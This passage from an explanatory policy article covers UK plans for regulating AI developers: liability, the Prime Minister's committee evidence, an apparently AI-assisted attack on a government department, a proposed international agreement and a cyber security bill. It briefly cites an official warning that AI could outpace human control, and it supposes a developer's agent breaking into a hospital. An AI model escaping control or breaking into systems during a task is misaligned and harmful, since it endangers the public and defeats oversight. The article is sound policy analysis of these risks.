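Even if victims could sue the developer directly, the developer might use an indemnity clause in its contract to make a small software company pay instead. The law would have to limit such clauses to give the largest developers a financial reason to prevent harm.

### The government's plans

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees, including Byrne. Three days earlier, somebody had attacked the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI, though there was no evidence they had taken personal data (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026).

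He also read from a letter in which AISI warned him that, if nothing changes, AI could improve too quickly for people to control. AISI stressed that it was highly uncertain about this, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

Burnham's main answer is the international agreement that he wants countries to sign in Manchester in November 2027. Its four aims are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The aims of openness and independent checks match parts of the committee's plan. But 10 Downing Street's announcement of his proposals, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, includes only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill would bring data centres and managed IT providers under stricter security rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours.

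The bill would help after an attack like the one on the Department for Work and Pensions, although the government has promised only to review whether its own services should be covered. It is a poor substitute for a law on AI developers because it focuses on organisations that suffer attacks. If a developer's agent broke into a British hospital, the hospital would have to report what it knew, but the developer might know much more and could have known it sooner.

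Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. More testing is useful, but AISI would still need the developers' permission to do it. For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, which is close to the voluntary system the MPs had just called inadequate.

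President Trump is an obvious obstacle to his international plan, having written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could weaken or block an agreement. The committee also supports a treaty, but says that seeking one must not delay safeguards at home. It asked ministers to publish their negotiating objectives within three months. Governments normally respond to select committee reports within two months, so a response would be expected by mid-January, ten months before the Manchester summit.
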